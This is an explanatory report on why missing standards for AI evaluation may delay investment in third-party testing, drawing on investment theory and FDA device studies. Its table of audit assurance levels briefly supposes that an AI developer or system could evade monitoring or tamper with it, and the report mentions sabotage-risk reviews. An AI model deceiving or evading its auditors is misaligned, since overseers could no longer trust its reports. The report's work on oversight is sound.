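# How unsettled evaluation standards affect investment in third-party AI testing

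## What third-party AI testing consists of and which standards are missing

Third-party AI testing is the assessment of an AI system or its developer by an organization that neither makes nor buys the system. Government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial firms do this work. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, because without outside testers those companies judge the safety of their own products. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these developers, says outside testers can confirm a developer's results, check them by an independent method, and supply expertise the developer lacks.

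Third-party AI testing requires people, tools and money. It also requires some agreement on what to test, how to test it, what result is good enough and who is competent to judge. In late 2026 there was little such agreement, and there were few testers. Testers may be scarce because nobody wants to build a laboratory for a test that may change, because too few customers will pay for third-party testing, or because developers don't give testers enough access to do the work.

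### The basic terms

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. Similarly, a motoring magazine might measure a car's stopping distance from 100 kilometres an hour without judging whether that distance is acceptable. An audit checks a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, as when an accountant compares a firm's books with its bank statements and the accounting rules.

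Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product meets a standard or a legal requirement. The maker can sometimes do this itself. A European toy manufacturer, for example, can often test its own toy and then put the CE mark on the box. For some riskier products, EU law requires a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state. Certification is a narrower term for a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard, such as a safety laboratory's mark on the underside of a kettle. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent, as when a national accreditation body inspects the laboratory that analyses a town's drinking water.

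Writers on AI do not all use "audit" and "assurance" the same way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for a check of a system's outcomes, mostly after release, and "assurance" for work that also examines how people built the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both under "audit" but requires that the auditor have deep, secure access to information the company does not publish. This requirement affects any count of testers, because under that definition a group that sends questions to a public chatbot has done an evaluation but not an audit. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users.

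### Four layers of standard

People who say AI testing lacks standards may mean any of four things, which can be illustrated by testing a kettle. The first is an acceptance criterion, such as how hot the handle may get. The second is a test-method standard, an agreed procedure for measuring a property so that two laboratories get comparable results. For the kettle, it would specify where on the handle the thermometer goes and how long the water boils first. The third is a rule on which laboratories are competent to take the reading. The fourth is the access and independence a laboratory needs, which here means a kettle from the ordinary production line, enough time with it, and the freedom to report a bad result.

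Acceptance criteria were the least agreed-upon part of AI testing. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria existed for frontier systems, and that regulation generally requires developers only to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor can still hold a company to its own promises, which is useful, but two companies with very different promises could both pass.

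Formal standards work has tended to avoid setting thresholds. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have a technical specification on the quality of AI systems, but it "does not state exact metrics and thresholds" because these vary from system to system, according to its entry in the AI Standards Hub catalogue. A draft from IEEE, the engineers' association, goes further by including criteria and a scoring scheme for trustworthiness. Its working group approved a first version in April 2026, but the draft is still some way from becoming a published standard.

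When a proposal does contain a number, the number may describe a harm rather than a test score. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite a draft bill that the developer Anthropic put to the US Congress. The bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a biological attack, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, on a scale that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Tests don't measure such harm directly, so someone would still have to work out which score on which test corresponds to that level of risk.

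Measurement methods were further along, though mostly in draft. In 2025 NIST, the US government's measurement institute, set out to write a "zero draft" of a standard for AI testing. It planned to hand the text to the American committee that sits on the relevant ISO/IEC subcommittee and then give up control of it, so that the outcome would depend on the usual consensus process. In August 2026 NIST was still collecting comments on an AI evaluation framework, according to ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American standards.

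Governments also worked together on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the European Union, the United States, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026, the network produced its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Best practice is looser than a test-method standard, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) reported that members were still raising questions about how to evaluate agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. UK AISI also described more basic questions about what evaluators with limited money and time should measure first, how much of a method they should disclose when disclosure might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, and how flexible a report template should be.

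There are technical reasons for the slow progress. Benchmark questions leak into training data, a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) depends on the skill of the people doing it. Even a shared procedure can give readings of uneven quality. In a joint exercise on agents that the network ran in 2025, the automated judges that scored the answers were least reliable in Kiswahili, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

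Standards for competence exist in related fields. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, covers bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its internal procedures for AI. A body could meet both standards without knowing how to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Kalkar and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators existed. They also point out that competence is hard to certify while methods are unproven, because a laboratory may apply a test perfectly and the test may still not support the conclusion that people draw from it.

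American states have passed laws on third-party AI testing even though standards are missing. California's SB 813, from September 2026, allows a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". An Illinois law of July 2026 requires auditors of frontier developers to be "competent" but names no authority to decide who is. Several proposals would create an oversight body to make that decision.

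The clearest written standard, at least among testers, covered access and reporting. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, whose first version is dated 4 December 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended freedom to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, the methods and how results are presented. Their payment may not depend on the findings. Anyone who directly holds shares in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should not take part.

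SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write AEF-1, has described how it applies the standard. The group asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. Its public reports state which versions it could access and whether that access was too limited to support a judgement. Developers see a report before publication and can flag confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results.

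AEF-1 does not require developers to give testers access. The two sides still have to negotiate an agreement, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says it must cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. The paper acknowledges that the parties may not foresee every form of access an evaluator will need. European law may eventually require more. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, described a draft EU rule in April 2026 that spells out the Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models. The draft covers model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the provider's own employees have.

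Adan and colleagues raise a different concern, that AEF-1's conditions may assume resources that poorer evaluators lack, because organisations that already had computing power and model access did most of the drafting.

### The parts of testing capacity

Testing capacity is the laboratories, tools, computing power and trained staff available for third-party testing. An investor who worries that the standard might change cares mainly about how much of its value each part would keep.

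Staff skills keep most of their value if testing standards change. A person who can design a sound experiment on a model, or break its safeguards, can do so under different rules or for another employer. But qualified staff are scarce, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with the developers' own employees and contractors. General software tools are also reusable. A program that feeds tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the result will work for both biology questions and hacking exercises. Computing power is more flexible still, since a tester can rent it by the hour, but many evaluators depend on credits that a cloud company or a developer can withdraw.

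The value of a private test set depends on keeping it secret and on how well it measures one particular property. SecureBio keeps "holdout" tasks that it shares with nobody, plants marker text in its evaluations to detect leaks, and gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train towards particular questions. Such a set is expensive to replace, and if a future standard prescribes different questions or a different property, most of the money spent on it is lost. Private test sets still attract some investment. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, has announced a programme that will offer private benchmarks as a service, with practice runs, official tests and a risk label that summarises the results. The programme's success depends on customers accepting MLCommons's choice of what to measure.

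Secure facilities fall in between. Vetted staff, controlled devices and activity logs are useful for almost any confidential engagement. But a tester that builds its own secure site may find that developers insist on testing at their own premises, or that a later rule requires a different arrangement. One alternative is a protected computing environment in which neither side sees the other's secrets. OpenMined, which makes software for this, has tried it with Anthropic and the British institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

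Legal accreditation is the hardest part to transfer to other work. An authority grants it for a defined scope under a specific set of written requirements, so a tester may have to apply again if those requirements change. Kalkar and colleagues would keep the scope narrow, so that a body accredited to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess cyberattack capabilities. This would protect the public from unqualified testers, but a tester would also lose more if it guessed wrong about which kinds of testing will be in demand.

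### What an audit requires and costs

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of what audits of different depths would require. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an outsider can place in an auditor's conclusion. The dates in the table are their expectations as of January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on heavy investment beginning soon.

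| Level | Time and access | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system; queries to several versions of the model; a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of model internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
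| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous oversight; full access to all models; authority to examine any area | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including inspection of hardware and unannounced visits | Evasion techniques that nobody had thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

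The authors say their cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty". Nobody had yet sold assurance at the two highest levels, and the authors considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of the time. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples of AAL-1.

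A high level on the scale means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, which could be that a company's safeguards are poor. The scale therefore helps settle what access an auditor needs and how to word the finding, but it does not settle the acceptance criteria.

At these prices, the market might be small. If ten developers, a number chosen only for illustration, each bought one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, total revenue would be $10 million. That would support a few specialist firms but would not obviously pay for large laboratories.

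### Three explanations and what each predicts

If missing standards are the main thing holding back investment, customers would be willing to pay, and investors would be waiting to learn what to build. Investors would hire staff and write general software early, but put off private test sets and accreditation. Spending should rise soon after a standard appears, even where no law requires anyone to buy a test.

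If a lack of demand is holding back third-party testing, a new standard should change little by itself. We would expect testers to complain more about too few orders than about unclear rules, and capacity to grow wherever a law, an insurer or a large buyer requires independent testing, even where standards are still rough. Tech Policy Press's description of the field seems to fit this explanation, with official interest in independent assessment growing while the assessors remain small and their funding fragile. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers mostly choose and pay for their own evaluations, an arrangement that leading companies and the Trump administration endorsed in a voluntary accord in 2026. But a lack of standards could also explain these facts, if funders hesitate because they cannot tell a good tester from a bad one.

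If lack of access were holding back testing, evaluators with enough money and staff would still produce thin reports, and they would say the developer had withheld the model version, time or documents they needed. Extra funding would do little until developers granted access or lawmakers required it. Testing of open-weight models, which anyone can download, should flourish while testing of closed models stayed scarce.

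The three explanations overlap. Brundage and colleagues point out that lawmakers who want to require an audit need criteria for the auditor to check against. Missing criteria can therefore keep demand low. A written standard on access also doesn't guarantee access, since an evaluator can adopt AEF-1 and a developer can still refuse to hand over the model. The most useful evidence comes from cases where one of the three changes while the others stay roughly the same.

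The two state laws come close to showing whether weak demand or unsettled standards do more to limit investment. California's law creates an official status for testers but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028 but doesn't specify what makes an auditor competent. If weak demand is the main limit, investment should follow the Illinois law. If investors are mainly waiting for someone to settle who counts as a competent tester, California's designation should attract money even though developers don't have to hire testers.

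## Economic theory: investing in a test before the standard is known

An investor who reads the California and Illinois laws can build a testing laboratory now or wait to see which tests customers and officials will want. Economists developed the theory of such decisions largely in the 1980s, with factories and power stations in mind. They found that a firm may do better by postponing an investment even when it expects a profit.

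### Why a profitable project can wait

Business students learn to invest whenever a project's net present value is positive, meaning that its expected earnings, converted into today's money, exceed its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that this rule fails when a firm can't recover the money it spends and can put off the decision. Money spent on a steel plant is hard to recover because the plant can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner can sell the plant only to another steel company, which won't pay much because it faces the same fall in demand.

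Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which is what an investor gains by delaying an irreversible decision until it knows more. But a firm that waits also gives up a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

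Bernanke (1980) gives a general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper published as an article in 1983. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. Possible good news isn't a reason to wait, because an investor who has already committed will profit from it anyway. Bernanke also shows that a wider spread of bad outcomes delays even investors who like risk.

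### A laboratory for test method A

Suppose a laboratory costs $10 million and can run only one test method, called A. In a year, a standards body will adopt either A or something else, each with probability 0.5. The laboratory's value, as of the day it opens, is $24 million if A becomes the standard and $2 million if it doesn't. All the figures are invented.

Building now gives an expected profit, in millions of dollars, of

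0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 2 − 10 = 3.

An investor who waits will build only if A wins. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

0.5 × (24 − 10) / 1.1 = 6.36.

So the investor should postpone the laboratory even though it is a profitable project. Bernanke's rule leads to the same conclusion. Delay costs about $0.64 million, because the profit from the good outcome arrives a year late, but it saves an expected $4 million by removing a 50% chance of losing $8 million.

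Raising the laboratory's value if A wins makes little difference to the decision. If that value were $40 million, waiting would still be better, at $13.6 million against $11 million for building now. It would have to reach $98 million before building now was as good, because an investor who waits can still obtain that value and loses only a year's interest on it.

Three other changes would make it worthwhile to build now, and they don't need to be nearly so large:

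- **Early revenue.** The laboratory might earn money during the year before the decision. If that revenue is worth $3.36 million on top of the values above, building now matches waiting.
- **A better fallback.** If the laboratory would keep about $8.7 million of its value when A loses, instead of $2 million, the two plans are again equal. The owner might achieve this by choosing equipment that suits several methods.
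- **Influence.** A laboratory that is already running A might persuade the standards body to adopt it. Building now matches waiting if it lifts A's chance from 50% to about 65%.

The last of these works only if the investor's own move improves A's chance. If everyone became more confident in A for some other reason, waiting would become more valuable too, and A's chance would have to reach about 86% for building now to be as good as waiting.

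Bernanke points out that uncertainty has no effect on investment if it is unlikely to shrink soon, because investors then have nothing to wait for. Suppose that building now would earn the laboratory an extra $1 million a year until the standard arrived. Waiting would still be slightly better if the standard were two years away, but worse if it were three. A standards committee that promises a decision next spring may therefore delay more spending than one expected to take a decade. The drafts that NIST and others were circulating in 2026 could have delayed spending in this way, at least spending specific to one method.

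Investors' uncertainty rarely resolves on a single date. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, modelled a project whose costs and benefits drift continuously, and found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The laboratory's expected value of $13 million is only 1.3 times its cost. Waiting brings better but never complete information, as Dixit and Pindyck (1994) stress in the book that set out this whole approach, so investors who waited for certainty would never build anything.

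### General tools before specialised facilities

The example treats the laboratory as one purchase, but a tester can usually buy it in parts. Suppose $3 million of the $10 million pays for staff and general software, which would still be worth $2 million if A lost. The other $7 million pays for equipment that suits only A. The tester could buy the general part now and add the rest in a year if A wins. The expected profit would be

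−3 + [0.5 × (24 − 7) + 0.5 × 2] / 1.1 = 5.64.

That is $0.73 million less than waiting to invest in anything, so the general part has to earn only that much in the meantime to justify an early start, compared with $3.36 million for the whole laboratory. Testers will therefore probably fund staff and general tools first and specialised facilities later. Investing in staff still carries some of the same risk, since, as Pindyck notes, a firm can't recover the costs of hiring, training and then dismissing people.

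Bernanke models an energy-importing country facing an oil cartel that may or may not last. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that use little. Either kind earns more than idle money, which earns nothing. Investors may still buy neither for a time, because they could not undo the purchase if they chose the wrong kind. Once the cartel looks durable, they rush to buy energy-saving machines. Similarly, investors might build neither a laboratory for method A nor one for its rival until the standards body had chosen, even if both could be profitable.

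A firm can resolve some uncertainty, however, only by starting the work. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, compares two projects. The first pays $2.80 when finished. Spending $1 has an even chance of completing it, and otherwise it needs another $4. The firm should spend the first dollar even though the expected cost of finishing, $3, exceeds the payoff. Half the time it gets $2.80 for $1, and the other half it can stop, so the attempt is worth $0.40. The second project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability, whatever the firm does. Building now earns $0.20, while waiting is worth $0.60 if interest is zero. Pindyck groups unpredictable changes in government regulation with these outside changes in cost.

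AI testers may doubt which method a committee will choose and whether a method measures what it is supposed to measure. They can resolve the first doubt by waiting, but resolving the second requires someone to build the test and try it on models. Small pilot projects can therefore be worth funding before any standard exists. Also, if every laboratory waits for the committee, the committee may have no proven method to adopt.

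The theory is mainly about when firms invest, and it gives no firm prediction about long-run capacity. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999) shows that a firm whose investments are irreversible may end up with more or less capital than a firm that can resell. One reason it may have more is that it can't get rid of capital it no longer wants. A count of AI testing facilities could therefore include some that still exist only because their owners couldn't sell them.

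### When everyone waits for everyone else

The investor discussed so far waits for outside information. Testers, developers and customers can also wait for one another, in which case that information may never arrive.

A certificate is worth more to its holder when more customers accept it. Suppose a certificate costs a developer $1 million. Fixing the faults found in testing is worth $0.3 million to the developer, and each large customer that accepts the certificate in place of its own checks saves the developer another $0.1 million. The developer comes out ahead only if more than seven customers accept the certificate. But a customer has little reason to learn what the certificate means until many of its suppliers have one. The market could therefore settle with either everyone or no one using the certificate.

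Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modeled products with this property, such as telephones. In the model, a customer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is what the product would be worth to them with no other users, and *v*(*y*) is the extra value from an expected *y* users. Each additional user adds value, but less than the one before. Customers guess *y* before they buy, and Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which the guesses are right.

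If rival products are incompatible, more than one market outcome may be possible. When customers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and the firm does then dominate. If all the products work together, there is only one outcome, in which the firms share the market equally. Certificates are compatible in this sense if customers accept one from any competent tester. A test-method standard makes this easier. If customers did so, an investor would not have to guess whose certificate will win, but would still have to guess how many customers want one.

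The same problem affects firms that supply the testers. Gandal's *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (2002) describes how makers of complementary products hesitate to invest in them until they expect enough users to join. In AI testing, those products might be training courses for auditors or software that produces reports in a standard format.

There is good historical support for the idea that people delay in this way. Farrell and Klemperer, in a 2007 handbook chapter, collect several cases in which competing standards slowed a whole market:

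- **Fax machines.** Inventors had a working idea in 1843, but incompatible systems held the market back for over a century, until manufacturers agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s.
- **AM stereo radio.** Several standards of similar quality competed. Radio stations avoided agreeing on one because they feared antitrust law, and the American regulator did not take the lead.
- **56k modems.** Two equally good standards coexisted and buyers held back. Sales picked up after an international body issued a third standard that everyone could rally around.

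Case histories like these can't show how fast each market would have grown with a single standard from the start. But they do show that firms may fail to agree even when agreement would help all of them. In the early twentieth century, any American car manufacturer could have copied another's specifications for ordinary parts. Apparently this wasn't profitable for a manufacturer acting alone, though it was once the industry did it together.

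Farrell and Klemperer also describe the "penguins" problem. Penguins on an ice floe all want to dive for fish, but the first one in is the most likely to meet a predator. The first developer to buy an unfamiliar certificate is in a similar position, because it pays the full price before customers know what the certificate means. In one model they describe, a little uncertainty about exactly when others will act can stop adoption entirely, because each party prefers to act slightly later than the rest.

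Competition can add to the delay. In a model by Rysman, firms in a very competitive market prefer to use a different standard from their rivals, even when sharing one has large benefits. Consumers may put off buying as a result. If a planner removes one of the two standards, consumers adopt the other immediately.

Private remedies are also possible. Economists who doubt that coordination failures last, notably Liebowitz and Margolis, argue that when everyone would gain from a change, an entrepreneur can make money by organising it. In the example above, a certifier could charge $1 million if at least eight customers accept the certificate and $0.2 million otherwise. The developer would then gain in either case. But the certifier would bear the loss if the scheme failed, so it would need enough capital to absorb it, and Farrell and Klemperer note that buyers may not believe a promised refund.

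Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a study for the British government, lists coordination failure as one of four barriers to the growth of AI assurance. The others are uncertainty about the AI market, poor information, and benefits that go to people who don't pay for the testing. The list comes partly from economic theory, so it is weak evidence of how much each barrier matters in practice.

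### How unsettled standards can raise returns

Some testers earn more while the standard is unsettled. When there is no agreed procedure, customers pay for expert judgement and have trouble comparing testers' offers. Once any competent laboratory can follow a published method, customers can choose on price and speed, and testing may become a cheap commodity. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) say in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that makers of specialised components may fight a standard for this reason. Their example is Ember, a networking start-up that allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep new standards away from its core technology. Katz and Shapiro likewise found that firms with strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society.

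In the laboratory example, income from bespoke work counts as early revenue. If each engagement left a profit of $0.4 million, the tester would need nine in the first year to make building now as good as waiting. Nine is a lot in a market with perhaps ten frontier developers, and a tester that depends on so few clients might not stay honest. But a small team of experts working from rented offices has a much smaller investment to recover. Both theories predict that skilled people will find funding before large facilities do.

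A laboratory that opens after the standard is settled could also be worth less than one that opened earlier. Suppose an early laboratory would keep its full value of $24 million after A won because of its reputation, while a later one would have to compete on price. If the later laboratory would be worth less than about $16.6 million, building now is the better plan. Pindyck makes a similar point about markets with room for only one firm, where a firm that waits may lose the market to a competitor. Some narrow specialities in AI testing might be such markets.

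Early investors can also shape the rules. Farrell and Simcoe use a simple game in which two firms prefer different technologies. Each firm gets a payoff of *C* if both adopt the same technology and a smaller payoff, *B*, if they don't. The firm whose preferred technology becomes the standard also gets a bonus, *D*, which might come from patents, a head start or equipment it already owns. When *D* is close to zero, almost any way of coordinating will work well. When *D* is large, both firms still want a standard, but each will push hard for its own technology. For a testing company, *D* could include the value of its existing test sets and of the staff who know how to use them.

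Those who choose early tend to win such contests. Farrell and Saloner found in a 1985 model that everyone prefers to choose early when each person's choice affects the next. Economists call this the "New Hampshire Theorem", after the state whose early presidential primary gives its voters extra influence. This is one way an early laboratory could raise A's chances from 50% to 65%. The testing organisations that helped draft AEF-1 may have gained some of this influence.

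A contest to set a standard may reduce investment overall, even though it rewards the winner. The losers are left with equipment that few people want, and customers may hold back until they know who has won. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study which found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVDs. They add that when quality is hard to measure, conflicts of interest make users more sceptical of each firm's claims about its own design. This is likely to be a serious problem in AI testing, where outsiders often can't judge the quality of a test.

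### The risk of settling too early

A standards body can also choose a poor method and make it hard to replace. Farrell and Klemperer explain the mechanism with a model by Brian Arthur. People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, and each benefits more from a technology the more people have already chosen it. Most prefer B, but by chance the first few prefer A and choose it. The next person prefers B but would be its only user, so they choose A. Each choice of A makes it more attractive to the next person. Eventually everyone chooses A, even though most would have been happier if everyone had chosen B.

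In such a case, waiting has an option value for society as well as for a single investor. Farrell and Klemperer point out that typists in 1888 could not account for the chance that someone would later invent a keyboard better than QWERTY. Early users choose what suits them, and their choice limits the options of later users. An incompatible replacement then has to be much better than the original to succeed. Intel's former chief executive Andy Grove suggested "ten times better" as a rule of thumb.

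Economists disagree about how often markets get locked in to inferior technology. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence on keyboards and argue that markets typically move to the best technology available when the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, says governments should no longer use lock-in as a reason to intervene in innovation. Farrell and Simcoe think the dispute is hard to resolve because nobody can randomly assign early leads and observe the results.

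The sceptics' argument is weaker for AI tests, at least where a law specifies the method. A developer can't switch to a better test if the law requires the old one, whereas a typist who dislikes a keyboard can buy another. The measurement problems of 2026, such as benchmark questions leaking into training data, also make an early choice more likely to be bad.

An early standard will bring forward spending on specialised facilities only if it looks likely to last. Suppose A has just become the standard, but there is an even chance that the standards body will replace it within a year and cut the laboratory's value to $2 million. Building now is then worth $3 million and waiting is worth $6.36 million, the same as in the original example.

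One compromise is to standardise the parts of testing least likely to change. Farrell and Simcoe explain that when a product is made of separate modules, engineers can improve one part without redesigning the others, and several designs can compete at once when nobody knows which is best. A standard for AI testing could fix how testers gain access, keep records and report results, while leaving them free to change the tests themselves. A laboratory would then keep more of its value if its preferred method were not adopted. Some areas may not need a single method. Several digital image formats coexist because each suits different uses, and tests for biological and cyber risks could coexist for the same reason.

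### Doubt about whether anyone will have to buy

These calculations all assume that customers will buy the test once the standard is known, which is a separate uncertainty. Suppose the laboratory is worth $24 million if A becomes the standard and a law also requires developers to buy the test, and $2 million otherwise. The table compares the two plans, assuming that both questions will be answered in a year and that neither answer affects the other.

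| Chance that A becomes the standard | Chance that developers must buy | Build now ($ million) | Wait a year ($ million) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Certain | 14.00 | 12.73 | Build |
| 50% | Certain | 3.00 | 6.36 | Wait |
| Certain | 50% | 3.00 | 6.36 | Wait |
| 50% | 50% | −2.50 | 3.18 | Wait |
| Certain | None | −8.00 | 0 | Never build |

An even chance that standard A will lose has exactly the same effect as an even chance that nobody has to buy the test, so we can't tell from a delay alone whether investors are waiting for a standards committee or a legislature. With both doubts present, adopting A would double the project's value from $3.18 million to $6.36 million, but the investor still wouldn't build until the law was clear. Lack of access to models would have much the same effect, since a laboratory can't test a model it can't obtain.

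If developers are certain to need some test, unsettled standards only delay the laboratory. An investor can wait a year and build it for whichever method is adopted. But if developers don't have to buy a test and don't want one, nobody will build a laboratory, even if the standard is perfectly clear.

A tester with guaranteed customers has good reason to hire before the standard is known, because its staff will be useful under either method. Without customers, flexible testing tools earn no more than specialised ones. A shortage of staff as well as specialised facilities would therefore suggest weak demand or poor access rather than an unsettled standard.

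The assumption that the two answers are independent may be wrong, because legislators may refuse to require a test until a credible method exists. In the extreme case, they would be certain to require the test if the standards body adopted A and certain not to otherwise. Adopting A would then settle both questions, and the investor should build immediately. The standard would appear to have caused the investment by itself, although part of its effect would have come through the law.

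Illinois, with its compulsory audits, resembles the second row of the table, and California, with its voluntary scheme, is closer to the third. A tester might reasonably wait in both states, but in Illinois it risks missing the first customers if it waits until after the audits start in 2028.

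## Statistical studies of firms facing unsettled rules

Economic theory explains why a firm might delay an investment while the rules are unsettled, but not how often firms do so or how much the delay matters. Several economists have tried to measure both with data on medical device makers, power companies, internet providers and a broad sample of German businesses. None of them studied testing firms, so their results apply to AI testing only by analogy.

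The studies also deal with different problems. In some, a rule or standard didn't exist yet, while in others, firms had reason to fear that the government would withdraw an existing one.

### Medical devices without published criteria

In the United States, a company can't sell a new high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, asked whether the first device of its type takes longer to get approved than later ones. The study covers 847 approved devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. The devices belonged to 249 "product codes", the narrow categories into which the FDA sorts devices by design and function. An earlier version of the study is a chapter of Stern's dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*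 (2014).

The first device in a code took 7.2 months (34%) longer to get through the approval process than the next device whose maker applied after the first one's approval. The extra delay fell almost entirely on the first device, with no clear disadvantage for the second, third or fourth. Stern estimates that tying up capital for that long cost a company at least $6.7 million, about 7% of the $94 million it typically spent to bring a high-risk device to market. But the first device usually had the market to itself for 3.8 years, so being first could still be profitable.

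For new drugs, the first applicants had slightly shorter reviews than later ones. Stern thinks drugs differ from devices here because the FDA has long had specific requirements for drug applications, including clinical trials that usually run in three phases. Evidence for a device can take many forms, and the company and the FDA typically go through at least two rounds of questions and answers. In one extreme case, Acorn Cardiovascular believed in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

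A first device could take longer to approve because reviewers don't understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what evidence the company should submit and how reviewers should judge it. To separate these explanations, Stern used the fact that a device can be the first in its FDA product code even when reviewers already know the technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it gave new product codes to some defibrillators with modified designs, such as two electrodes in the heart instead of one.

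Stern sorted cardiovascular devices into eight families, such as stents, heart valves and defibrillators, and estimated the effects of both kinds of novelty together. Being first in a product code added 5.3 months to the delay, but being first in a family added nothing, as the estimate was about one month less. She concludes that unfamiliar technology explains little of the delay.

That conclusion is probably too strong. There were only eight families, so very few devices could be the first in one, and the 95% margin of error runs from about 12 months shorter to 10 months longer. A new code also means that the design has changed in some way, which reviewers may have needed time to understand. The result is good evidence that delays can continue after reviewers know the basic technology, but weak evidence that doubt about the technology doesn't matter.

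Stern's other test is more direct. Between 2008 and 2010 the FDA published criteria for four groups of cardiovascular devices that it had already been approving. For example, it had received applications for five drug-eluting stents and approved four before it published a document explaining how it would evaluate such stents. Average approval times were shorter after publication in all four groups.

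| Device group | Criteria published | Average approval time before (months) | Average approval time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 |

These averages don't account for other differences between the earlier and later devices. Stern therefore matched each device with two similar ones from groups that never received published criteria. On her most cautious estimate, publishing criteria shortened the process by 6.1 months, or 41%. Her other methods gave reductions of 8.4 to 10.1 months.

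This is the most relevant estimate for a missing standard, but only 15 of the 64 applications came after the criteria were published. The FDA also didn't choose the four groups at random, and it may have written criteria for devices that were becoming easier to review anyway.

Some of the apparent improvement may also arise because slow applications are missing from the data. Stern's main analysis left out devices submitted after 2007, because the slower applications from those years would still have been awaiting a decision and so would not have appeared. But the criteria came out in 2008 or later, so every application that could have benefited from them falls after that cut-off. Matching on year of submission should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

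The FDA wrote criteria for each group after several companies had gone through the process without them, so even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the agency could have written good criteria at the start. The first companies paid to work out what counted as good evidence, and their competitors benefited from that work.

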